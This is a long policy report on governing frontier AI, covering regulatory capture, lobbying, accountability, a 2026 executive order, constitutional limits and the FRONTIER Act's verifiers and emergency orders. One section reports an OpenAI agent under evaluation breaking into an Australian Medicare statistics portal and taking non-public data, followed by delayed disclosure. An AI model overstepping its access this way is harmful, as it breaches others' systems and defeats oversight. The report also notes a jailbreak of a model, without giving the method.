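Gujarat already required auditors to renew their certificates every two years, barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could revoke their certificates for false reports. These safeguards had not prevented widespread false reporting while plants chose and paid their auditors.

Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so they can't say how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. If a plant can still choose its auditor, the auditor benefits from a reputation for leniency even when someone checks the readings, and a plant can pay a randomly assigned auditor on the side if nobody checks. They also caution that the results may not apply to other sectors or countries.

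The Federal Aviation Administration's certification of the Boeing 737 MAX shows a similar weakness in a regime where the regulator has a full veto. Under a programme that Boeing joined in 2009, Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the agency's behalf. Boeing selected, paid and managed these employees.

The 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down without the pilot's command, and it did so repeatedly before both crashes. In October 2019 a review panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and foreign regulators found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work on it was adequate. The panel also saw signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the agency.

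In a September 2020 report, the House transportation committee's majority staff went further. They found that a Boeing pilot in a 2012 simulator test had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated, and had considered the result catastrophic. Several employees who represented the FAA inside Boeing knew about this, but the staff found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

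Not every official review blamed delegation. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was effective and advised improving rather than dismantling it. Companies' engineers had also helped certify many safe aircraft. Without a comparison group like the one in Gujarat, nobody can show that government inspectors would have caught the problem.

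Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the representatives a company chooses, and a manager who interferes with their work can face penalties. Boeing still pays its representatives. In 2024 an expert panel found that Boeing had made retaliation against them harder but not impossible.

In both cases the regulator had strong powers on paper but depended on information from people whose income came from the company under review. Illinois's audits will have the same weakness. The state bans payment that depends on the result, which deals with one of Gujarat's problems, but an auditor who wants the work again next year still has a reason to be lenient. The state could instead collect the fee and assign the auditor.

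Copying the rest of the Gujarat experiment would be harder. In Gujarat, the second team could measure the same chimney with the same equipment, usually within a couple of weeks. Two honest teams testing an AI model may get very different results, as METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest, so a disagreement wouldn't prove that the first team had lied. Rechecking works better for factual questions, such as whether the developer ran the tests it described and reported all the results. There may also be so few qualified auditors that assigning them at random makes little difference.

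### Company influence on AI laws

The classic worry about capture is that established companies obtain expensive rules to keep out competitors. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. The cost of proving that a medicine works is far easier for large drug companies to bear than for small ones, and many smaller banks disappeared after the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010. If an application to release an AI model cost $20 million, a company with $70 billion in annual revenue would spend about 0.03% of it on the application, while a company with $100 million would spend 20%.

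The state AI laws don't fit this pattern well, because their main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, but that law imposes more duties on Anthropic than on a start-up, which makes it a poor barrier to new competitors. Anthropic could still have had a selfish motive, since it already did much of what the law requires and some rivals did less.

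Companies can also use their influence to keep regulation weak. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture and now think it is probably more common. Most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees worried about weak regulation or none at all, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One of those three thought barriers to entry didn't matter when a training run already cost a billion dollars.

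The fate of the state bills gives that worry some support. CSIS found that the strictest bills failed, while more modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law. California's SB 1047, for example, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after strong opposition from industry, and none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains that requirement.

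The removal of outside evaluation from New York's bill comes closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test, but it is less clear that the removal harmed the public. A legislator who shared Guha and colleagues' doubts about AI audits could have opposed compulsory evaluation for good reasons. Showing capture would require evidence that legislators gave in to companies' opposition and that compulsory outside evaluation would have done more good than harm.

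CSIS prefers another explanation, which it calls coevolution. The same companies, researchers and civil society groups took part in discussions in several places, and some of the groups had the same philanthropic funders. Lawmakers also needed to know what developers could do. In this explanation, laws resemble company practice because everyone was learning from the same small group of people. CSIS also found that, in one respect, the laws go further than the framework Anthropic had recommended to legislators. They all require measures to protect models from theft.

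When a company backs a rule that would constrain it, its support is plausibly informed. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national safety requirements. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, he also supported the compulsory audits in the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan US House bill, though OpenAI did not endorse the whole bill. An independent organisation would have to judge whether a company's safety protocols were rigorous enough, not just whether the company followed them.

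How much OpenAI has conceded depends on the details. Lehane also wants leading developers to write industry standards together. If auditors applied those standards, the companies would be judged by rules they had written themselves. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, raised a similar problem. It would have let private bodies approved by the attorney general certify models, and certification would have helped developers defend themselves against some lawsuits. A developer could support such a bill because it wants outside scrutiny, legal protection, or both. Another California bill, AB 1405, would have required AI auditors to register with the state. Registration could keep out unqualified auditors, but it would not stop developers from picking the most lenient registered auditor.

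Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, defined 27 patterns of capture and found 249 cases of them in 100 news articles about the EU's AI Act negotiations and three global summits. One of the most common was the claim that regulation stifles innovation. The count shows how often such behaviour appeared in the news. But a company that says regulation stifles innovation has captured a regulator only if policy changes as a result, and the claim is sometimes true.

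Some scholars fear "information capture", in which companies overwhelm regulators with technical material that nobody else can match. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looks for this in the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. The paper finds little support for the idea that public comments alone allow information capture.

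The study covers only written submissions, so it can't measure private meetings. A company that can meet an official has less need to cite evidence in writing. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. They also report that companies that support regulation in public are often much less supportive in private.

Election spending is easier to see. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said it would support candidates who shared its view of technology and oppose those who didn't. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. In August 2025 the firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political group that started with more than $100 million in commitments. Its first target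 for the 2026 elections was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

This spending shows an attempt to influence policy but doesn't, by itself, show that policy changed. It also shows that AI companies disagree, which makes it harder for any one of them to control Congress. But such money can affect the law even if no legislator loses an election. Other legislators may see what happened to Bores and decide not to sponsor a similar bill, and there would be no public record of that decision.

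### Which protections have evidence

Advocates of an independent body can reply that good design protects it from capture. The most familiar protection is fixed terms for its members. The best evidence for fixed terms comes from the studies of central banks, but these provide little evidence about resisting pressure from a regulated industry. *Trump v. Slaughter* has also made fixed terms much less secure at most federal bodies.

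The evidence for banning officials from taking jobs with regulated companies is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But in 2015 Ed deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission who later joined law firms had generally enforced the law more aggressively, perhaps to show off their skill. A ban would also make it harder to recruit AI researchers. A waiting period limited to the companies whose models an official had judged would make sense, because she could still work elsewhere in the field.

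Changing who pays has better support. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. High pay for inspectors isn't enough by itself. Duflo and colleagues also cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

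Moss and Carpenter describe further protections against capture, supported more by case studies than by experiments. Agencies with their own scientific expertise, such as the FDA, seem to have kept more distance from industry than the federal firearms bureau has from gun dealers. Courts can strike down decisions that lack a basis in evidence, and mine inspectors become stricter after widely reported disasters. Dividing oversight among several agencies could make it harder for a company to win over all of them, but where expertise is scarce, each agency might then depend more on the industry.

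The strongest evidence is for random assignment, central payment and repeated checks, but it covers only the three used together, and only people who take measurements. No comparable experiment has tested how to protect a commissioner who decides whether a risk is acceptable. There are too few frontier developers for a state to repeat the Gujarat design by dividing companies into two large groups. It could still choose a second team to repeat a random fifth of each auditor's checks without warning, and remove auditors from the list if their reports proved false.

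## Accountability: who must answer for a decision

Honest and well-informed people will still sometimes release a dangerous model or hold back a useful one. Accountability concerns what happens to them afterwards. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined it in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). An actor is accountable to a forum, such as a court, a parliament, a manager or the public, if the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

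A head teacher who overspends, for example, has to explain herself to the school's governors. If they never see the accounts, they can't judge her explanation. If they can neither discipline her nor cut her budget, the meeting may be unpleasant, but she can overspend again next year. Bovens would count the unpleasant meeting as a consequence, because he includes informal ones such as bad publicity, though a large company can often withstand those.

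### Who answers for a developer's decision

A large developer in California answers to several forums, but each has only part of what it needs.

| Forum | What it learns | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The safety framework and a report on each release | Criticise the company or stop buying from it |
| Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments | Read them and ask questions |
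| Attorney general | Whatever investigators can obtain | Ask a court for penalties |
| Court hearing a victim's lawsuit | Whatever evidence the two sides produce | Award damages |

The office that regularly receives explanations can't penalise anyone, while the attorney general, who can sue, has to seek them out. Under SB 53, he can ask a court whether the company followed its framework, but not whether it should have released the model. A court can consider that question in a victim's negligence lawsuit, but the victim also has to show that the model caused the injury. If a criminal gang shut down a hospital with help from three companies' models, each company could argue that the attack would have happened without its model.

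It may also be hard to identify anyone inside the company who made the decision. One team runs the tests, another builds the safeguards, and an executive sets the launch date after reading a summary of both. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Most of the safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined left unclear who made the final decision, so a company could pay damages without any individual having to explain why it released the model.

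If the developer instead holds back a model that would have sped up medical research, hardly anyone can demand an explanation. Patients have no legal claim to a product a company chose not to sell. Shareholders can complain about lost revenue, but that revenue reflects only the benefits somebody would have paid for. This gap probably matters less than the others, because competition gives developers a strong reason to release useful models.

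### OpenAI at an Australian inquiry

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent was researching medical spending while OpenAI evaluated the unreleased model behind it. It retrieved some non-public data but, according to the company, no patients' records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August. It waited until 10 September to tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, and did so by writing to an address meant for tip-offs from the public.

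On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. He apologised and said the company had learned that it was better to inform people early, "even with partial information". He said OpenAI would now notify affected organisations immediately, review its agents' tests back to November 2025, monitor the training of new models more closely and support compulsory reporting of breaches. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reported that Sam Altman had declined to attend.

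The inquiry therefore obtained an explanation, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese passed judgement by calling the incident completely unacceptable. Formal consequences for OpenAI are less evident. The federal police told the inquiry they had not begun investigating because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. McGuirk (2026), in *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, wrote that it was unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law. Qubit's *Ausztrália AI-hatóságot állít fel* (2026) cites Australian reports that it probably had not, and that the company should expect no further legal consequences.

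The next company to have such a breach may face larger consequences. On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by government agencies and announced a new AI safety regulator. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the regulator will be able to penalise companies that neglect security, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents rapidly. The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model does harm that the company didn't take reasonable steps to prevent. This would deal with the problem of many hands, at least for the company as a whole, because prosecutors wouldn't have to show that any one employee intended the harm.

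Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) notes that the recommendation is only for the government to "consider" compulsory reporting. But Albanese has promised that the new standards will include it, and the government plans to legislate in 2027. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, thinks fines won't deter such rich companies and wants their executives to face criminal liability.

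Companies that report on time should also get some protection from penalties. This is probably worthwhile, because Services Australia learned of this breach from OpenAI's email. Without some protection, a company that discovers a breach nobody else has noticed has a strong reason to keep quiet. The protection shouldn't cover penalties for the harm itself, or a careless company could avoid them by reporting quickly.

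The government also had to explain its own conduct. After OpenAI's email arrived, Services Australia took about a day and a half to notice it, and the prime minister's office did not hear of the breach for nine days. The public learned this because Senator Fatima Payman asked for the documents. The government published the review's recommendations but not its findings, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason.

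### Who answers for an agency's decision

American law requires more explanation from an agency than from a company. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a court can set aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Supreme Court applied that test in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), after a safety agency dropped a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in cars. The agency had doubts about the seat belts but had not even considered requiring airbags alone, so the Court made it reconsider. The judges only had to check whether the agency's reasons supported its decision, and didn't have to know whether airbags worked.

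An AI agency that refused to approve a model would have to pass the same test if the developer sued. The agency would therefore have to answer for withholding the model's benefits, whereas a developer that holds back its own model out of caution does not. But a developer can challenge a refusal more easily than opponents can challenge an approval. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors who opposed an abortion drug challenged the FDA's decisions to make it easier to obtain. The Supreme Court unanimously threw the case out because the decisions had not injured the doctors. Few people could show that the approval of an AI model had injured them until the model caused an accident, and a ruling against the approval would then come too late to prevent the harm.

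Victims can rarely make the agency pay either. Congress allows people to sue the federal government for negligence, but not over decisions that involve policy judgement. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court let the family of a baby who caught polio from a vaccine continue its lawsuit because the family alleged that officials had licensed the vaccine without the test data their own rules required. If the officials had received the data and misjudged it, the claim would probably have failed. An agency that misjudged a frontier model would answer mainly to Congress, which can hold hearings and cut its budget, and to the president, who can now dismiss the members of most such agencies.

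An agency is also easier to hold accountable if it must approve every model than if it can only issue stop orders, because it then has to produce a decision each time, and someone can examine its reasons. An agency that can only issue stop orders may fail to act without explaining why. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners awaiting execution asked the FDA to act against the use of unapproved drugs for lethal injections. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that courts should not normally review a decision not to enforce the law. A legislature that wants an agency to be accountable for how it uses stop orders should therefore require it to record why it did not stop a model after a serious warning.

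### Blame and excessive caution

When an approved product kills someone, there are victims, photographs and a signature on the approval. It is much harder to see when a regulator such as the FDA has mistakenly refused a product.

Suppose a model would bring the public $300 million of benefits but carries a 1% chance of a $10 billion accident. The expected harm is $100 million, so approval would leave the public $200 million better off on average. If the official expects blame for the whole accident but credit for only a tenth of the benefits, she weighs $30 million of credit against $100 million of expected blame and refuses. She may be as competent and public-spirited as anyone else, but her forum sees the harm from a wrong approval more clearly than the benefits lost to a wrong refusal.

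This can change when the people waiting organise. In October 1988 AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. The agency had already begun to widen access, and by 1992 it had created a faster approval route for drugs against life-threatening diseases. The activists had shown the harm of delay to the people who could question the agency.

An AI regulator might be less cautious than the FDA for two reasons. A developer refused approval would already be organised enough to sue, lobby and tell journalists what the public was missing. Many harms from AI would also be hard to trace to a particular model, and so to whoever approved it. If blame makes officials careful only about harms that can be traced to them, they may refuse a medical model over a visible risk to patients and approve one that makes cyberattacks slightly easier everywhere.

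A legislature could make both mistakes easier to see by requiring the agency to publish its estimates of harm and benefit with every approval and refusal. The estimates would often be poor, but reviewers could check them later and find out whether the agency's errors consistently favored approval or refusal.

### When approval protects the developer

If an approved model causes a disaster, the company that built it can blame the regulator for approving it. The regulator can reply that the company hid information, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX. If both are partly right, each may escape part of the blame.

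Whether a regulator's approval shields a company from lawsuits depends on the law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued the maker of a catheter that had burst inside him during heart surgery. The Supreme Court ruled that the FDA's approval of the device blocked his claims under state law, because Congress had barred states from adding requirements for such devices. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court allowed a musician to sue a drug company after she lost an arm because of an injection. The FDA had approved the drug's warnings, but Congress had passed no similar bar for drugs, and the company could have strengthened the warnings itself.

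A bill that requires approval for AI models could therefore settle the question in a sentence. A developer that disclosed everything and did what the regulator asked should arguably be protected, since otherwise it might also have to satisfy juries in fifty states. But that protection would give the developer less reason to look for dangers the regulator had missed. *Wyeth* seems the better precedent for frontier models, because the developer keeps learning about its model after approval and can act on what it learns sooner than an agency can.

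### The federal review of models in 2026

The United States had no law requiring government approval of AI models in the summer of 2026, but its government twice influenced whether a frontier model was available. The formal basis for reviewing models is an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. The draft order had asked developers for access up to 90 days before release, according to a Politico report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026).

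The signed version is milder. Its opening, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, credits American success partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Its review process works as follows:

- Several agencies, including the Treasury and the National Security Agency (NSA), design a classified test to identify "covered frontier models", which are models with particularly advanced cybersecurity abilities. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) notes that the NSA has the final say on which models qualify.
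- The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners. The government must protect the company's secrets, and its assessment may build on tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains.
- The developer may also work with the government to choose those partners, so that operators of critical infrastructure can repair weaknesses before attackers get the same tool.

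This part of the order creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*. The agencies had until 1 August to set up the test and the access scheme.

The export-control directive that barred foreigners from Anthropic's Fable and Mythos came on 12 June, long before that deadline. Export law generally treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, so the bar covered foreign residents too. Anthropic concluded it could comply only by shutting the models down for everyone. The suspension lasted until 30 June. Fable then returned with new safeguards that limit what it can do and route more requests to weaker models.

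The fullest criticism comes from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. It objects that no one knows what made the models too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough. Anthropic said it had tested the model with government officials and received assurances that it was safe. The government then based its case for the controls on verbal evidence, without a report from any expert evaluation. The evidence concerned a jailbreak of Fable (a way round its safeguards) that another private organisation had raised, and the public heard about it only from the press. Anthropic got the controls lifted through private talks. Cato adds that OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model after a reported request from the White House.

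Although Cato opposes approval regulation in general, it considers the informal arrangement worse in some ways than an agency like the FDA. Congress would at least have defined such an agency's powers, and the agency would have to publish reasons that companies could contest. Cato wants Congress to pass a law with clear limits.

Not all of Cato's argument follows from the facts it gives. It describes the export controls as a sign that companies that refuse the voluntary tests will face retaliation, but Anthropic says it had cooperated. The order also didn't require the review process to exist until August, so the suspension is poor evidence of how that process works. It is better evidence that a voluntary scheme doesn't limit what the government can do by other means.

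The government had a plausible reason to act quickly and say little. Officials who learn that users can bypass the safeguards on a powerful hacking tool can't wait for months of hearings, and publishing the method would help attackers. But that hardly justifies keeping secret the standard the government applied. The government could have said what level of ability it considered unacceptable and what Anthropic had to fix, and published the evidence once the weakness was gone.

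A court might not have been able to demand even that. Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from the usual judicial review of agencies. If the directive relied on that Act, Anthropic could have raised constitutional objections but not an ordinary claim that the decision was arbitrary.

### What the Constitution allows

Requiring a licence to release a model may conflict with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. American courts are most suspicious of prior restraints, which prevent publication instead of punishing it afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government argued that national security was at stake.

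Courts have not settled whether a model counts as speech. The closest cases concern computer code. In the 1990s the government required a licence to publish encryption programs online, under the same kind of export controls it used in June 2026. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish his program, sued. In 1999 a panel of federal appeal judges held that the requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint. Their court withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before a new ruling. In 2001 a different appeals court accepted that code is speech, yet upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copied DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed.

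On that reasoning, Congress could probably require a licence that depends on whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, but almost certainly not one that depends on the political opinions in its answers. Published weights are a harder case than a hosted service because they are a little like a published program, but nobody can read billions of numbers and learn an idea from them.

If courts did treat a release as fully protected speech, the approval procedure would have to change as well. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court required such a board to decide quickly, go to court itself if it wanted to ban a film, and prove there that the film was unprotected. Applied to AI, these requirements would remove a main attraction of approval regulation, because the regulator would have to persuade a judge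 to block a release, instead of the developer having to persuade the regulator to allow it.

Other limits apply even if a model isn't speech. The Fifth Amendment normally entitles a company to notice and a chance to respond before the government takes away something the company has a right to, though in an emergency the hearing can come afterwards. The president also needs authority from Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency could claim a power of great economic and political significance. Control over every frontier release would surely qualify, so a president who wanted a general licensing system would need a new statute.

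### How legislatures control the bodies they create

When Congress creates an agency by statute, it needs a way to keep the agency to its purpose. Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued in *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987) that one of the main ways is to set rules the agency must follow when it makes decisions. In their account, requirements to hold hearings and give reasons, which are often seen as protecting citizens, also protect the politicians who passed the law.

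Politicians need the protection because correcting an agency afterwards is difficult. Suppose strictness towards AI runs from 0 to 100. The House of Representatives wants 40, the Senate 50 and the president 60, and they pass a law meant to set it at 50. If the agency applies the law at 60, the House and Senate would like to return to 50, but the president prefers 60 and vetoes the correction. If the agency chooses 40, the House blocks any change. The agency can therefore pick anything from 40 to 60 without being overruled, unless two thirds of both chambers are willing to override a veto.

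Procedures limit this drift before it happens. If an agency has to publish a draft and take comments, it can't surprise Congress with a finished policy. The people affected will read the draft and complain to their representatives, who therefore don't have to watch the agency themselves. Congress can also decide whose complaints influence the agency by choosing who may take part and who may sue.

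The burden of proof may be the strongest of these tools. McCubbins and colleagues compare new drugs, which the manufacturer must prove safe and effective, with chemicals under a 1976 law that required the government to prove the danger. As a result, the government restricted few chemicals. By assigning the burden of proof, Congress settled much of each policy without deciding individual cases.

This theory makes the contrast between procedural rules and independent decisions less sharp, because a legislature that hands a decision to an agency still needs procedural rules, which bind the agency instead of the developer. For frontier AI, Congress could require the agency to publish its tests for comment, explain each decision and accept evidence from outside security researchers. Rules that favour certain groups can also preserve the influence of those who had the most power when the law passed,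 who may include the developers.

The evidence that procedures steer agencies as intended is mixed. Steven Balla (1998) studied how officials responded to doctors' comments on a new fee schedule for Medicare, the American health programme. Congress had meant the reform to help some kinds of doctor at the expense of others, but he found that the comment process did not favour the intended beneficiaries. Procedures also control only the powers they apply to, so the government could still have suspended Fable under export law, whatever Congress had required of an AI agency.

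### A name, a date, a number and a tested stop

Laws that fix all this will take years. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose something a developer could do at once and alone. It would publish who inside the company can stop a model and who answers for going ahead, who outside checks the decision and what they can do if they disagree, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. An answer counts only if it contains:

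- a named person with authority over the decision, not a committee or a job title;
- the date on which the arrangement began or will begin;
- a number that someone else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge;
- a stop that somebody has used, or tested in front of independent observers, or else an honest statement that neither has happened.

A developer could meet SB 53's duty to describe its internal governance by writing that a senior committee reviews serious risks and may delay a release. That statement would be true even if the committee never met. Readers would learn much more if the developer named the person who can delay a release and disclosed whether that person had ever done so.

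Naming one person is meant to keep responsibility from being lost among many people, but it could also produce a scapegoat or make that person too cautious. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. They would therefore judge how the person decided rather than how things turned out. Reviewers would ask whether she disclosed the evidence, admitted the uncertainty and answered warnings in writing. She could then defend a reasonable release that ended badly, but not one that ignored a warning and happened to turn out well. This is fairer, but it rewards good paperwork, and a company could learn to write excellent answers to warnings it did not intend to act on.

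Publication alone meets only the first part of Bovens's definition. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept this, and say that a name on a record that can change nothing is "decoration". They want contracts, and then laws, to add consequences, including an outside supervisor who can halt certain actions. Three of them work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, so they could benefit if companies adopted the idea. They would also have someone record and review the supervisor's every decision not to act. They cite the Swiss financial regulator, which worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

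## Combinations: procedural rules with an outside power to stop

A town that regulates building work needs both a code and an inspector. The code sets how strong a beam must be, and the inspector can halt the work if a beam is too weak. If there were no inspector, a builder in a hurry could ignore the code. Builders also need the code to know what the inspector will accept, and an appeals board needs it to judge whether the inspector has been unfair.

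In 2026 American AI policy included both procedural rules and an outside power to stop, but did not combine them. California's SB 53 set rules but gave no official the power to hold back a model. In June the federal government stopped foreigners from using Fable and Mythos without rules written for the purpose. LawAI, a legal think tank, argues that even if the decision was justified, the company got no due process.

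The main proposals in Congress therefore combine rules with a power to stop a model. They differ in who writes the standard, who checks compliance, who can order a stop and on what finding, and who reviews that order.

### Private verifiers with a public licence

The checker can be a private body. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes a market in private regulators. The government would set the result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators to work out how to achieve it. Every company would have to hire one. Because the regulators would compete for customers, they would have a reason to find cheaper and better methods. The government would take away the licence of any regulator whose clients missed the target.

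This design could ease the shortage of expertise, since a private regulator can pay more than a government agency. It can also change its tests without a new law. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes the idea, argues that AI is too hard to measure and changes too fast for anyone to write perfect rules and leave them unchanged.

But companies may prefer the most lenient verifier to the best one, and the government can punish leniency only if it can see the results. Car accidents happen often enough to count, but AI catastrophes may not. Suppose that a strict verifier's clients have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a lenient verifier's clients have a 2% chance. Over five years, the strict verifier has a 95% chance of a clean record and the lenient one has a 90% chance. The government could hardly tell them apart by their records before a catastrophe, so it would have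 to judge their methods instead.

Those methods are still immature. In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for federal regulation that included audits and severe-risk evaluations. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that these requirements rely on evaluation methods that do not yet exist. Licensing can keep out verifiers that have no credible plan, but it can't make up for inadequate methods.

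California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, included only part of Hadfield and Clark's proposal. They would require developers to hire a regulator, but that version of the bill made certification voluntary, so a developer that failed to get a certificate could still sell its model. AB 1405 covered only an earlier step, the registration of auditors.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), its five original cosponsors included the Democrat Lori Trahan. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that the two had published a 269-page draft on AI in June and then split it into separate bills.

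The duties grow with the size of the company. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report at release and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A developer that has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years must write a safety framework, follow it and hire an auditor every year. A developer above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must also hire an independent verification organisation.

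Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), developers still write their own frameworks, but a new under secretary of commerce for AI security sets minimum requirements for them. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) calls this rulemaking power "narrow", while Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls it very strong. Both descriptions are defensible, because the power covers few subjects but includes what a framework must contain.

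The auditor checks whether the company followed its framework, as in Illinois. The verifier judges whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough, so a company can no longer pass just by following weak standards. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. SB 53 contains nothing like this, but the test is loose. A model expected to save 10,000 lives would pass even with a 1% chance of killing 500,000 people, because the expected number of deaths is 5,000.

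Each very large developer hires its own verifier, which gives the verifier a reason to be lenient. The bill partly offsets this by requiring the under secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if a model it assessed turns out not to meet the standard. Revocation is not required if the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make, so verifiers have a reason to put their doubts in writing. But the bill also protects verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they are guilty of wilful misconduct.

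The verifier must report at least every six months, to the developer and the under secretary at the same time. The developer then has 14 days to describe how it will respond, and the verifier has seven more days to say whether that response is enough. If the verifier discovers that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must report that within seven days. A developer that doesn't reply faces penalties of up to $1 million a day.

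However, the bill doesn't clearly penalize a company that replies and then does too little. It lists fines for refusing access, missing deadlines and misleading officials, but it doesn't expressly let the under secretary order the company to make the corrections. Fathom, which otherwise praised the bill, wants the government to be able to push companies to close such gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

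There may be an indirect way to block a release. The under secretary could require every framework to commit the company to holding back any model that fails a particular test. Releasing such a model would then violate the company's framework, which the bill obliges it to follow, and the attorney general could ask a court for an injunction. The outcome is uncertain, because a developer would surely argue that Congress did not mean to authorize a release ban through a rule about frameworks.

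Two details of the under secretary's role look like mistakes. She may raise the computing threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it, so she can't extend the law to equally dangerous models trained with less computing power. The bill also does too little to establish her office, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* argues. It establishes her post in a definition, sets no fixed term, and leaves the appointment to the secretary of commerce.

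### The emergency order

The secretary may suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". He must consult the under secretary but can overrule her. The bill defines a catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does, with the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion.

If a verifier finds such a risk, it must tell the secretary within 72 hours. He can then issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement. Normally he must first let the company respond and fix the problem, but he can skip that step if there is no time. The order takes effect when the company receives it and lasts up to 45 days. To issue a final order of 90 days, he needs a written finding with reasons, and he needs a new finding each time he renews it.

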